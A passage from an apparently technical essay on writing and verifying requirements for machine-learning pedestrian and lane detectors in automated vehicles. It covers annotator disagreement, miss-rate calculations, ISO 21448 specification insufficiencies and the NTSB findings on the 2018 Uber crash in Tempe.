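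A project can check a dataset's consistency by looking for nearly identical images with different labels, but completeness is much harder to check. Delseny and colleagues say that a complete dataset must be representative of the real environment, and they explain why nobody can show this beforehand for images from an open environment. They contrast street scenes with a set of nearly 90,000 mammograms, which all show the same part of the body and come from a carefully calibrated process. For street images, engineers can detect some ways in which a dataset is unrepresentative, but they can't prove that it is representative, so they can't show that it meets the white paper's completeness criterion.

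They also report a disagreement within their group over whether only the test set needs to be representative. Dropping this requirement for training data would make the data easier to collect, but teams might discover weak training data late, and the process would lose one level of verification.

Both camps want written requirements for the data, but they disagree about whether the dataset itself is the specification, which matters when labels are wrong. Suppose annotators failed to label 200 wheelchair users as pedestrians. If the dataset is the specification, a model that ignores wheelchair users meets it. If the dataset is only evidence or training material, both the labels and the model are defective. Giving the written requirement priority over the labels seems safer, because engineers then have a reason to correct the labels. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019)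 suggests a useful compromise, in which a written specification of the test data serves as the model's requirement. Unlike the data, this specification can cover images that nobody has collected yet.

Other researchers use the word "specification" for different things. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports Kästner's view that the trained model is itself a specification, learned from data. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) uses this idea to explain why a system with correct code can behave wrongly. But a model cannot violate itself, so on this view engineers can only ask whether it is the specification they wanted. Berry instead counts the performance measures, their acceptable values and the context that justifies those values as the specification, so a model can fail to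 meet it.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on vehicle safety mostly treats data as something to check against requirements. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025), which covers a safety argument for automated valet parking, requires engineers to show that the datasets satisfy the network's functional requirements. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) analyses the hazards that insufficient datasets can cause. This work fits Salay and Czarnecki's view better than the idea that data are the specification.

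By contrast, teams building systems on large language models increasingly encode requirements directly as trusted reference datasets, scoring rules and thresholds, and rerun these checks throughout the system's life, according to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026). This gives testers definite tests to run, but it defines the correct answers only for cases the team has collected.

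Aviation committees have responded partly by limiting where developers may use machine learning. In slides from August 2025, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes draft guidelines that set system-level requirements to guide performance, data quality and process, but do not apply to functions at the two most demanding assurance levels. The committee would have less reason for this limit if it thought such requirements could fully replace a conventional specification.

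One technical response to this argument is to use "perception contracts", which *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) adopts because machine-learning modules lack specifications. For each true state of the vehicle, a contract gives a set containing every output the perception module may report. Engineers then try to prove that the vehicle is safe for every output in the set.

For example, suppose a car 1.9 metres wide drives in a lane 3.5 metres wide, which leaves 0.8 metres on each side when the car is centred. If the contract guarantees that the reported position is within 0.2 metres of the true one, and the steering keeps the reported position within 0.4 metres of the centre, the car is never more than 0.6 metres off centre and stays in its lane. The contract is partial, because it allows many reported positions for each true one, but it is strong enough for this proof.

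The method works for lanes because engineers can measure the car's true position independently. They could write a similar contract for the distance to an obstacle. A contract about whether the obstacle is a pedestrian would need a true answer for each case, and borderline figures don't have one. Even for lanes, engineers build the contract from data and check it against recorded inputs and outputs, so the proof is only as reliable as that sample.

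*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using large AI models to help write more constraints. It notes that safety requirements are rarely complete formal specifications, because the relevant knowledge is scattered across regulations, incident reports and people's unstated expectations. The AI would draft constraints, and engineers would check them for consistency and against evidence. This could help a project team find constraints it had overlooked, such as the raised arm. However, the paper is a research agenda, and even with a longer list of constraints, someone would still have to decide the borderline cases.

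### Precise constraints in an incomplete set

Under ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, a single requirement should be unambiguous and verifiable, and a set of requirements should be complete. Partial specifications can do well on the first two criteria and still fail the third, as these possible requirements for the 10-metre example show:

| Requirement | How to check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The component shall not report a pedestrian taller than 3 metres | Measure the height with lidar | Almost everything under 3 metres |
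| Shifting the image by up to 20 pixels shall not change whether the component reports a figure that stays fully in view | Shift recorded images and compare the answers | Whether the original answer was right |
| The component shall report each standing person whose head, torso, arms and legs are all visible within 10 metres | Compare the reports with people's judgement of the images | People who are sitting, lying or partly hidden |
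| The test recordings shall include at least 500 wheelchair users | Count them | How the component should treat other mobility devices |

Different readers could interpret each requirement in nearly the same way, and a tester could check it. The third is weaker because someone still has to judge what each image shows. Together, the four fail the strict test in IEEE 830, which required a defined response to every class of input. The project also has to check that the requirements don't conflict, as the 8-foot condition and the condition on body parts did.

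The requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" is still needed once the four constraints are in place. A detector could satisfy all four and still miss every wheelchair user, because the fourth only requires the recordings to include wheelchair users. The original requirement gives engineers a reason to treat those misses as failures and add another constraint.

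## Verifying a requirement against human judgement

Most projects rely on annotators instead of a definition of "pedestrian". The annotators follow a written instruction to mark the pedestrians in the test recordings, and testers score the model against these reference labels. The requirement can then set a maximum miss rate, such as "the component shall miss no more than 0.1% of the labelled pedestrians in the test recordings". Anyone with the recordings and the labels can check it.

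### What a score against labels verifies

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, set out the logic of such a check. Ideally, the model M would give the specified answer for every possible input i:

> M(i) = S(i)

Burton and colleagues describe S as the specification "or ground truth", so the labels serve as the missing specification. They then replace the equation with the weaker claim that, for every input that meets stated assumptions, the model fulfils certain guarantees with at least a target probability. Testers measure the pass rate on a sample of tests and argue that a high enough rate implies a high enough probability on the road.

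That argument depends on four further claims: the sample can reveal the faults that matter, it is representative of the inputs, the measured score correlates with real performance, and the result extends to inputs outside the sample. None of them covers whether the labels are right. For the pedestrian requirement, a project also has to claim that the annotators' instruction matches what the requirement's writer meant. Without this claim, a score of 99.9% shows only that the model agrees with particular annotators following a particular instruction.

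The difference between the two claims hardly matters for an adult walking along a pavement, because any sensible instruction leads to the same label. For skateboarders and drivers getting out of cars, however, one claim can be true while the other is false.

A score also gives little information about why a model succeeds. Burton and colleagues trained a network on CityPersons, a dataset of street scenes, and found parts of it that respond mainly to a person's lower body. On 383 test images, these parts responded in 80% to 85% of cases when the lower body was visible, but in only 5% to 25% after the researchers masked it. Counting misses would not have revealed this dependence on legs, which could matter when detecting people behind parked cars.

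### A detector that passes and fails the same test

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 candidate objects, meaning figures that count as pedestrians on at least the widest reading of the word. Of these, 9,800 are clearly pedestrians and 200 are borderline. The detector misses 5 of the clear pedestrians and rejects 120 of the borderline figures, and the requirement allows a miss rate of 0.1%. The verdict depends on how many borderline figures the annotators labelled as pedestrians:

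| Borderline figures labelled as pedestrians | Labelled pedestrians | Misses | Miss rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (narrow reading) | 9,800 | 5 | 0.05% | Passes |
| Half | 9,900 | 65 | 0.66% | Fails |
| All (wide reading) | 10,000 | 125 | 1.25% | Fails |

The middle row assumes that the detector rejects 60% of the borderline figures the annotators included, the same share as overall. The detector then fails if the annotators count 9 or more of the 200 as pedestrians. The same model can therefore pass at one supplier and fail at another with identical outputs, even if neither supplier has made a mistake.

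Let b be the share of borderline figures, q the share of them that the detector rejects, and c the miss rate on clear cases. The miss rate is c on the narrow reading and (1 − b)c + bq on the wide reading, a difference of b(q − c). Here b is 2% and q is 60%, so the difference is about 1.2 percentage points, twelve times the limit. This detector would pass on both readings only if no more than about 8 of the 10,000 figures were borderline.

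With 5 misses in 9,800, a tester can be 95% confident that the true miss rate on clear cases is below about 0.11%, but that bound is just over the limit. Ten times as many recordings with the same rate of misses would lower the bound to about 0.065%. The gap between the narrow and the wide reading would stay at 1.2 points, because it comes from the labels and not from chance.

Contested labels restrict how low an error limit can be set and still be verified. If annotators could reasonably label 2% of the figures either way, a limit of 0.1% mostly tests whether the detector labels those figures as the annotators did. To verify the stricter limit, a project has to reduce the share of borderline figures, for example with a rule that a driver becomes a pedestrian when a foot touches the ground.

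The project could also set two limits, such as 0.1% for clear pedestrians and 20% for borderline figures. The detector in the example would meet the first and fail the second, and engineers would learn more from these two results than from a single verdict. Each figure needs at least two independent labels to check whether annotators disagree. The project should fix the list of borderline figures before running the detector, so that a supplier can't reclassify a miss as borderline afterwards.

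### How much annotators disagree

*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* reports on seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies, held between December 2021 and April 2022. One participant described labelling whether another vehicle is in the car's own lane. The participant said this causes a lot of confusion among annotators when the car is changing lanes, because it is unclear which lane is its own, and when a road has double lines of which only one is valid.

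Another participant's team rechecks scenes from rainy nights because it suspects that annotators label people less accurately in them. Better light would remove that doubt, but not the doubt about lanes.

Participants also had trouble working out how good the labels need to be. One explained that an engineer may know roughly how accurate a driving function has to be without knowing how precise the annotation must be, because that depends on how the software works. Developers have to translate one into the other, and they lose details in the process. Another participant said that their team specifies many classes because nobody knows how it will want to combine them later. This is a good way to handle borderline cases. If annotators give skateboarders their own class, testers can calculate both the narrow and the wide miss rate from the same labels, and the team can change its definition of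 a pedestrian without relabelling the data.

These interviews show that confusion occurs, but not what share of labels it affects. (*Automotive Perception Software Development*, the other 2023 study of perception practitioners, draws on the same interviews, so it isn't independent evidence.) A project therefore has to measure disagreement in its own data. Czarnecki and Salay suggest doing this to assess conceptual uncertainty, their term for the room a definition leaves for different interpretations. Experts can assess it qualitatively, and a project can assess it quantitatively from how often annotators disagree, together with their comments.

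A high overall agreement rate can mislead. Suppose two annotators independently label the 10,000 figures in the example and disagree on 10 of the clear pedestrians and 80 of the borderline figures. They agree on 99.1% of all figures but disagree on 40% of the borderline ones, and their overall disagreement rate of 0.9% is nine times the miss rate the requirement allows.

Asking both annotators to look again helps separate the causes of their disagreements. Most of the 10 disagreements on clear cases are probably slips, which one annotator will correct. The other 80 will mostly remain, and they show where the labelling instruction needs another sentence. Czarnecki and Salay similarly list accidental mistakes and limited knowledge of the concept as separate reasons why annotators disagree.

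One approach is to compare perception with physical measurement, where engineers report an uncertainty because they can't know the true value exactly. On this view, a test score is only one piece of evidence about how uncertain the component's outputs are. The comparison works better for a pedestrian's distance than for the class of a borderline figure, because that class may have no true value.

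### Lane markings as an easier case

*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Shahbeigi, 2025) surveyed methods for deriving requirements on trained components. It found little work that derived these requirements systematically or traced them to requirements on the whole system. Later that year, *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) attempted both for a function that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway. A trained model finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker estimates the car's distance from the lane centre, and a controller steers.

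The top-level requirement is that the car stays within the safe drivable area with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this, the paper derives the perception requirement that the error in the car's estimated sideways position may not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane 3.7 metres, so a centred car has 0.95 metres on each side. The tracker may extrapolate from old detections for at most 0.94 seconds, which the paper equates with 94 frames. That implies 100 frames per second, so 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres at its assumed speed of 31 metres per second.

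They propose a sentence pattern for requirements on the trained component, with a slot for each thing a tester needs. The table fills the slots with their lane figures and with invented figures for the pedestrian example.

| Slot | Lane detection | Pedestrian example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Part of the operational design domain | Daylight, dry road, up to 30 km/h |
| Condition | Lane markings are visible | A pedestrian is within 10 metres |
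| Metric | Error in sideways position | Share of frames in which the component misses the person |
| Relation and acceptance criterion | At most 0.66 metres | At most 20% |
| Input number | 143 consecutive frames | Any 5 consecutive frames |
| Probability of failure | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour | 1 in 1,000 encounters |
| Confidence | Left for later work | 95% |

The pattern clearly improves on "the lane detector shall output the detected lane positions", which gives a tester nothing to measure. But in the pedestrian column, the vague word has only moved to the condition slot.

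Shahbeigi and colleagues face a small version of this problem, because debris and worn fragments of paint can look like lane markings. They use a length threshold of 30 centimetres, which they give as the minimum for a standard intermittent marking, and plan to refine it through testing. The threshold settles most cases because annotators can measure length. It doesn't specify how faint the paint may be, so annotators can still disagree about a badly worn line.

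### Why the accuracy limit is 0.889 and not 0.973

The case study ends with three lower limits on the model's classification results. Accuracy, the share of all inputs it classifies correctly, must be at least 0.889. Recall, the share of real markings it finds, must exceed 0.910. Precision, the share of its reported markings that are real, must exceed 0.995.

The accuracy limit is puzzling because Shahbeigi and colleagues also derive a stricter one. For errors that tend to persist from frame to frame, they use an initial failure rate P and a factor of 1.05 by which the errors grow. The chance of failing throughout 143 frames must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so they conclude that P must be below 0.027, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973.

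They don't print the equation, but one version of it reproduces their figure. Suppose the chance of an error is P in the first frame, 1.05P in the next, 1.05²P in the one after that, and so on. Multiplying all 143 chances gives

> P¹⁴³ × 1.05^(0 + 1 + … + 142) < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so P < 0.027.

If this reconstruction is right, the model has a flaw, because with P at 0.027 the chance of an error exceeds 100% from the 76th frame on. Capping that chance at 100% would allow a P of about 0.24, or an accuracy of only 0.76, so 0.973 would be stricter than the model's assumptions justify.

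They give a different reason for the lower limit, however. They write that they balanced the 0.973 against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results" and selected 0.889 as a practical lower bound. The mitigations presumably include the tracker, which can bridge short gaps. They give no calculation for this change, although it raises the permitted errors from 27 to 111 in every 1,000 inputs.

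They also keep the limit of 0.027 on total errors when they calculate recall and precision. A model with 7% errors therefore meets the accuracy requirement but exceeds the limit they used to derive the recall and precision requirements. The accuracy requirement never changes a result, because a model with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995 has an accuracy of at least 0.905, whatever share of the inputs contains markings.

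The recall and precision limits also do not guarantee that total errors stay below 0.027. If 90% of the inputs contain a marking, as one might expect on a highway, a recall of 0.910 allows missed markings on 8.1% of all inputs. The guarantee holds only if fewer than about 29% of the inputs contain a marking. A fourth requirement limits the mean squared error of the detected positions to 0.66 metres, but a squared error is measured in square metres, and a mean squared error of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres.

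The paper has these faults, but it is short and leaves its full derivations to later work. Its chain from the vehicle down to the model is still the useful part, because writing down each step lets a reader find the gap. A better version would give 0.973, or a corrected figure, as the target for the model alone and state separately how many errors the tracker can tolerate, so that testers could check each claim.

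### Two ways of making pedestrians measurable

Gauerhof and colleagues wrote requirements for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing in the UK in daylight. The requirements narrow down where a pedestrian has to be, but not what counts as a pedestrian. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, its perception component must identify pedestrians who are on the crossing or close to it, where "close" means within one metre. The component may not miss anyone in more than 1 in 5 frames, and it must place each person within 50 centimetres of their actual position.

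They justify the 50 metres by the distance a car needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h if it loses 20 km/h per second. Braking at that rate takes only 25 metres, so the limit leaves about 1.5 seconds for the component to make up its mind. The rule about one metre is a good example of a harmless cut-off. It treats everyone near the crossing as intending to cross, so its errors are mostly unnecessary stops. (The exception is someone 1.2 metres away who then steps out, whom the scenario assumes away.)

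The requirements on the data also use the word "pedestrian". The images must show pedestrians "of a type that may use crossings on UK roads", and every pedestrian must be "correctly labelled". The second requirement assumes that a correct label exists. The researchers also could not check it for JAAD, the public dataset of pedestrian behaviour that they used, because they found no information about any process for ensuring that its labels were right. They noticed that the dataset contained no people with disabilities and no crossings in the UK, and that most of its pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. They saw these gaps only because they had written the requirements down first.

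*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes an emergency braking system, SMIRK, whose developers adapted these requirements for a simulator. In its operating conditions, a pedestrian is one of eight figures in the simulator's catalogue: six adults in different clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. All other objects are spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids or cylinders. The simulator tracks which pixels belong to the figure, so it generates the reference labels without annotators.

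Within this world, the requirement has one interpretation and anyone can check it. The component must identify at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres and miss no more than 7% within 50 metres. The developers trained the detector on three of the figures and verified it on three others, including the boy. It identified 96.1% within 80 metres and missed 0.18% within 50 metres. But it raised too many false alarms, so they added a "safety cage" that rejects images unlike the training data. With the cage, the system identified 94.4%, missed 3.2% and met every limit. The cage increased the misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927 of 92,592 images.

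If training data define the class, the cage may reject some pedestrians. A wheelchair user on a real road looks unlike any of the three figures used in training. Even if the detector recognised them, the cage might reject them as an anomaly, and a rejected object is never reconsidered. The tests can't detect this problem because the simulator has no wheelchair users.

Exact labels didn't remove the need for human judgement either. The developers count a detection as correct if the area shared by the model's box and the reference box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, is at least 0.5. In one image, the model drew a box around the visible part of a pedestrian at the edge of the picture, but the result was 0.3. The reference box was much taller because it included a single pixel lower down that probably belonged to the same person. For example, if the model's box is 20 by 20 pixels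 and one pixel stretches the reference box to 20 by 66, the result is 400 / 1,320, or 0.30. The developers call the reference box in that image questionable and point out that braking would have been right.

The SMIRK team also tested the whole system. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. Such tests avoid part of the labelling problem because testers can identify a collision without annotated bounding boxes, but they still have to choose which figures to put in front of the car.

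| | Crossing in the UK | SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | People of a type that use UK crossings, on or within one metre of the crossing | Eight simulated figures |
| Source of labels | Human annotators | The simulator |
| Limit on misses | 1 in 5 frames for any person | 7% within 50 metres |
| Main weakness | Nobody can check that the labels are right | The class leaves out most of the people on real streets |

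The two cases illustrate a trade-off between complete verification and realism. SMIRK's developers could verify their requirement completely because they had removed every borderline case, so the result applies only where such cases don't occur. Gauerhof and colleagues kept closer to real streets but could not show that their data met the requirements.

### Human performance as the reference

A project can ask whether a model does as well as people, instead of whether it gives the right answer. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a requirement that software can check. If a change to an image, such as added frost or blur, doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the model's answers either.

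One study recruited about 2,000 participants online, showed them images for 200 milliseconds each, and asked whether each image showed a car. It used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each of eight kinds of change, and five people judged each image. The visual change was measured on a scale from 0 to 1 to find the point at which human performance dropped significantly. For frost, people's accuracy did not drop significantly until the change exceeded 0.84, and their answers stayed the same as for nearly unaltered images up to 0.91.

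This gives two requirements. Within the first range, the model must be as accurate on the altered images as on the originals, which a tester can check only with labels. Within the second, the model must give the same answer for the original and altered images as consistently as it does when the changes are barely visible. This requirement is an invariant, so a tester can check it without labels.

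None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The shortfalls were often small. For example, ResNet50, a widely used network, classified 99.5% of the original images correctly and 99.1% of those with added noise. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that human performance may seem too hard a standard, but suggest that training on the full range of changes might enable models to reach it.

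The experiment has limits as a basis for pedestrian requirements. The participants judged cars, which are borderline cases much less often than pedestrians. They saw still images on a screen, whereas a driver watches a moving scene and can slow down to look again. The thresholds apply only to images like those in the experiment, so a project with a different camera would have to repeat it. Most importantly, the method measures whether people can still recognise something through frost, not where they draw the boundary of the category. It therefore can't settle whether a skateboarder counts as a pedestrian if participants disagree even when the image is clear.

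Berry (2022), in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, uses human performance to set the required recall and precision. Several experts label the same images, and the project combines their answers into an agreed set. It then scores each expert against that set and averages the results. These averages are the humanly achievable recall and precision, which the AI should match or beat. Berry guesses that both are around 99% for recognising stop signs in images, but says this needs testing.

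Berry includes the context in the specification because the same scores can meet the requirements of one use and violate those of another. Suppose an AI searches 1,000 images, of which 200 are relevant, and returns 400, of which 190 are relevant. Its recall is 95% and its precision is 47.5%. If people then check the 400 images by hand to build a training set, this may be good enough, since they don't have to check the other 600. In a moving car, nobody has time to check, and the same precision would cause constant unnecessary braking.

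Berry's approach suits contested labels because measuring the experts first gives the project a realistic idea of the strictest rate it can check. If the experts who define the labels reach only 99% recall against their own agreed answers, a 0.1% limit on misses is ten times stricter than they can achieve. Even a human-level limit doesn't settle every case, though. In the 10,000-object example, a 1% limit would still pass the detector on the narrow reading (0.05%) and fail it on the wide one (1.25%).

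A detector can also have a high average recall while missing an entire group of people. If wheelchair users make up 0.5% of the labelled pedestrians, a detector could miss all of them, find everyone else, and still reach a recall of 99.5%, better than the assumed human level. No human driver would miss every wheelchair user. A requirement based on human performance therefore needs separate limits for the groups the project knows to be at risk, such as children and wheelchair users, as well as one for pedestrians as a whole.

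Berry accepts that these measures are also vague, in that nobody knows where the boundary between a good and a bad value lies. If an AI just misses one threshold and beats all the others, someone has to judge the result. The project has then replaced a vague word with a vague standard of success. This is still progress, because engineers can use evidence about speeds, stopping distances and injuries to argue about a miss rate of 1.25%, but not to settle what "pedestrian" means.

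## How ISO 21448 handles an incomplete specification

ISO 21448 focuses on what the car does, so engineers can apply it while parts of the specification are missing. For example, a team that can't agree whether skateboarders are pedestrians can still find out whether its car would hit them. ISO 26262 is less help here because it assumes that the intended functionality is safe (ISO, 2022).

### From a gap to an injury

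ISO's 2019 edition gives the skateboarder example in a slightly different form from the account in *PCICF*. The detection algorithm recognises the person as a pedestrian but then rejects the object because its speed is implausible. Suppose the algorithm discards any pedestrian moving faster than 3 metres per second. In the terms of the 2022 edition, the gap leads to an injury in these steps:

1. **Functional insufficiency:** a specification or a technical capability falls short. Here it is the speed limit of 3 metres per second.
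2. **Triggering condition:** a person approaches on a skateboard at 5 metres per second, which activates the insufficiency.
3. **Output insufficiency:** the perception component leaves the person off its list of objects. ISO uses this term when the insufficiency lies in one element of the system, not in the vehicle as a whole.
4. **Hazardous behaviour:** the car doesn't brake.
5. **Harm:** the car hits the person, if they are in its path and neither they nor a driver can prevent the collision.

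Engineers can break this chain at several points. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system with its own sensing and processing stops the car. The speed limit is then a "multiple-point" functional insufficiency, meaning it leads to hazardous behaviour only if another element also has an insufficiency.

### What counts as an insufficiency of specification

Clause 3.12 of the published standard defines an insufficiency of specification as a "specification, possibly incomplete" that contributes to hazardous behaviour when one or more triggering conditions activate it. The definition also covers specifications that leave a vehicle unable to handle foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising a hands-free motorway function.

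ISO's 2021 draft already had the words "possibly incomplete", but it covered only specifications "leading to" hazardous behaviour. The published standard changed this to "contributing", which matters for perception because failing to detect a person often causes harm only if a second system also fails. The speed limit can therefore count as an insufficiency even though it is only part of the cause.

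Both versions illustrate the definition with a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because of specification gaps. The published version adds that the sign isn't part of the specification. This case is easier than the skateboarder because road authorities publish catalogues of signs, so an engineer can add the missing one, but no authority publishes one for pedestrians.

According to a note in both versions, an insufficiency can be known or unknown at a given point in the system's life. A specification may therefore be insufficient even though every reviewer has approved it. By contrast, a review under ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 can find only the gaps its reviewers think of.

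The word "possibly" also matters, because a specification can be complete and still dangerous. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which models errors and failures in automated driving, gives the example of a vehicle specified to brake too weakly in a given scenario.

Under ISO 21448, a gap in the specification is an insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour. Suppose a slow shuttle stops for everything above 15 cm, whatever its class. When a driver is halfway out of a parked car, the component may report a pedestrian or part of the car, and the shuttle stops either way. The specification is incomplete by the strict test in IEEE 830, but the unsettled label is not an insufficiency. Of the 200 borderline figures in the test set discussed earlier, the team would have to settle only those whose label changes what the vehicle does.

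A gap in the definition of "pedestrian" that is harmless now may begin to matter if a later software update uses the class to predict where people will move, even though the definition has not changed. The team also has to establish that a gap is harmless. ISO 21448 uses the term "potential insufficiency of specification" when it is not yet known whether the gap can contribute to hazardous behaviour, and most borderline cases should probably start in this category.

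### Specification or performance?

The other kind of functional insufficiency is a performance insufficiency, a limitation of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), which applies the standard to software that plans a car's path, gives examples of both kinds. A motorway function that can't process signs missing from its specification has an insufficiency of specification, while a front radar with limited range has a performance insufficiency.

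ISO also treats misclassification as a performance insufficiency, in an example where emergency braking software mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. Nobody doubts that the software was wrong, because a road sign is clearly not a vehicle. A missed skateboarder is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what the project has written down:

| Project documents | Kind of insufficiency | Remedy |
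|---|---|---|
| Skateboarders count as pedestrians | Performance | More recordings or a better model |
| Skateboarders don't count, and no other requirement covers them | Specification | Change the definition or add a requirement |
| "Pedestrian" has no definition, and annotators group skateboarders with cyclists | Disputed | Decide who counts, relabel, then retrain |

The disputed case seems better described as an insufficiency of specification, because nobody can measure a shortfall in performance without an expected result. ISO 21448 covers both kinds of insufficiency, so the safety work can go ahead before the carmaker and its supplier agree on which one applies.

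The distinction affects how the team fixes the miss. If the team records it as a performance problem and collects 500 new recordings of skateboarders, annotators still need to know which label to use. Without a decision, some may label skateboarders as pedestrians and others as cyclists, and the new data could make the model less consistent.

*Risk Management Core* (2023) states that ISO 21448 gives general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for addressing specification insufficiencies. This criticism seems too strong for driving behaviour, since the 2021 draft has a ten-page annex section on specifying a driving policy, the rules for which vehicle actions are acceptable. It is fairer for perception classes, because the 2022 edition's clause on analysing insufficiencies has separate headings for planning algorithms and for sensors and actuators,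 but none for defining what the sensors should recognise.

### The four scenario areas

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the team knows about them and whether they are hazardous. ISO numbered the areas and gave a goal for the first three in 2019:

| Area | Scenarios | Goal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Enlarge or maintain | An adult walks across in daylight and the car stops |
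| 2 | Known, hazardous | Reduce to an acceptably small level | Tests have shown that the car doesn't brake for skateboarders |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Reduce as far as acceptable effort allows | The car doesn't brake for skateboarders, but nobody has noticed |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | None | The car would stop for a unicyclist, but nobody has tried it |

Area 2 doesn't have to be empty when the vehicle goes on sale. In one of ISO's worked examples, engineers remove every known cause of false emergency braking except a moving drinks can. They accept that one because they assume a moving can will very rarely be in front of the car.

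A team can place the skateboarder in an area without deciding whether the person is a pedestrian, because it only has to know what the car does. But the team may still use the vague word when it describes the scenario. If it has tested "a pedestrian crosses the road" with people walking, it may think it has also covered skateboarders and put them in area 1 when they belong in area 3. This could easily happen with the 2019 edition's sample list of scenario factors, where the only entry for people on foot is "pedestrian is walking across". ISO warns that the list isn't comprehensive.

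### One gap from discovery to operation

If the shuttle's developers wrote the speed limit of 3 metres per second into the software but never thought about skateboarders, the scenario is in area 3.

The team could find the limit by driving until a skateboarder appears, but analysis may be quicker. ISO 21448 recommends starting from the components' known limits to find scenarios that expose them, and also starting from road conditions and foreseeable misuse to find limits that matter. An engineer who asks which people move faster than 3 metres per second will soon think of runners, children on scooters and skateboarders. This works well for a programmed limit because an engineer can read it in the code. If a trained classifier has learned to ignore skateboarders, no line of code shows it, so the team depends more on thinking of unusual road users and on test driving.

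Once the developers know about the scenario, it moves to area 2 and they assess whether the risk is acceptable. The 2019 edition sets two conditions for leaving the function as it is. The probability of a hazardous event must be below the target, and there must be no scenario in which the vehicle's response is systematically unacceptable. The second condition is important for rare road users such as skateboarders. Ignoring all of them might barely change the overall probability, but a car that did so would fail the second condition.

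The developers then have to modify the function. They could remove the speed limit, add an independent braking system, keep the shuttle away from the skate park, or hand control to the driver if there is one. Clause 8.4 covers updating the specification, and the next round of analysis starts from the updated version.

In the 2019 edition, the inputs to the specification update are improvements, restrictions, warnings and measures against misuse. A team could therefore delete the speed limit, record the change and still leave "pedestrian" undefined. The car would be safer, but the next annotator still wouldn't know whether to label a skateboarder as a pedestrian. It would be better to record that decision in the glossary and the labelling instruction as well. The 2022 edition supports this, since a note to its definition of "specification" includes requirements that engineers derive from the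 specification, even if the company keeps them elsewhere.

The 2019 edition calls for retesting every release after the change with triggering events that have revealed potentially hazardous behaviour. Engineers also check whether the change has affected other functions. Deleting the speed limit might cause false alarms, for example if the limit had been filtering out reflections that looked like fast-moving people.

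Clause 13, which ISO added in 2022, extends the work to vehicles in use and covers what to observe in the field and how to evaluate and resolve problems. This is the part of the standard that comes closest to addressing open texture. If a town introduces a new kind of powered board two years after the shuttle's release, the developers can find the gap and repeat the process. The shuttle's list of detected objects leaves out anyone the component missed, so the developers also need raw sensor recordings and reports of near misses and sudden interventions.

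### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. A person pushing a bicycle is one of the hard cases discussed earlier. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists what it did instead:

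| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

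The changes of class were dangerous because the system predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions, but stopped using those positions whenever the class changed. It then treated a person walking steadily across the road as a newly discovered object that wasn't moving. Once it had classified her as a bicycle twice in a row, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as bicycles usually do.

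Better classification alone might not have been enough, because the system was designed to assign pedestrians an explicit goal, such as crossing, only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a pedestrian's path from their observed speed as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The test routes included urban roads at night at up to 45 mph, so people crossing between crosswalks were a foreseeable operating condition.

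The system also had a written rule for emergencies, which Uber's engineers intended to prevent violent braking for false alarms. If a situation required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, the system held back its planned braking for one second. If it still couldn't avoid the collision within those limits, it warned the operator and slowed gradually instead of braking fully.

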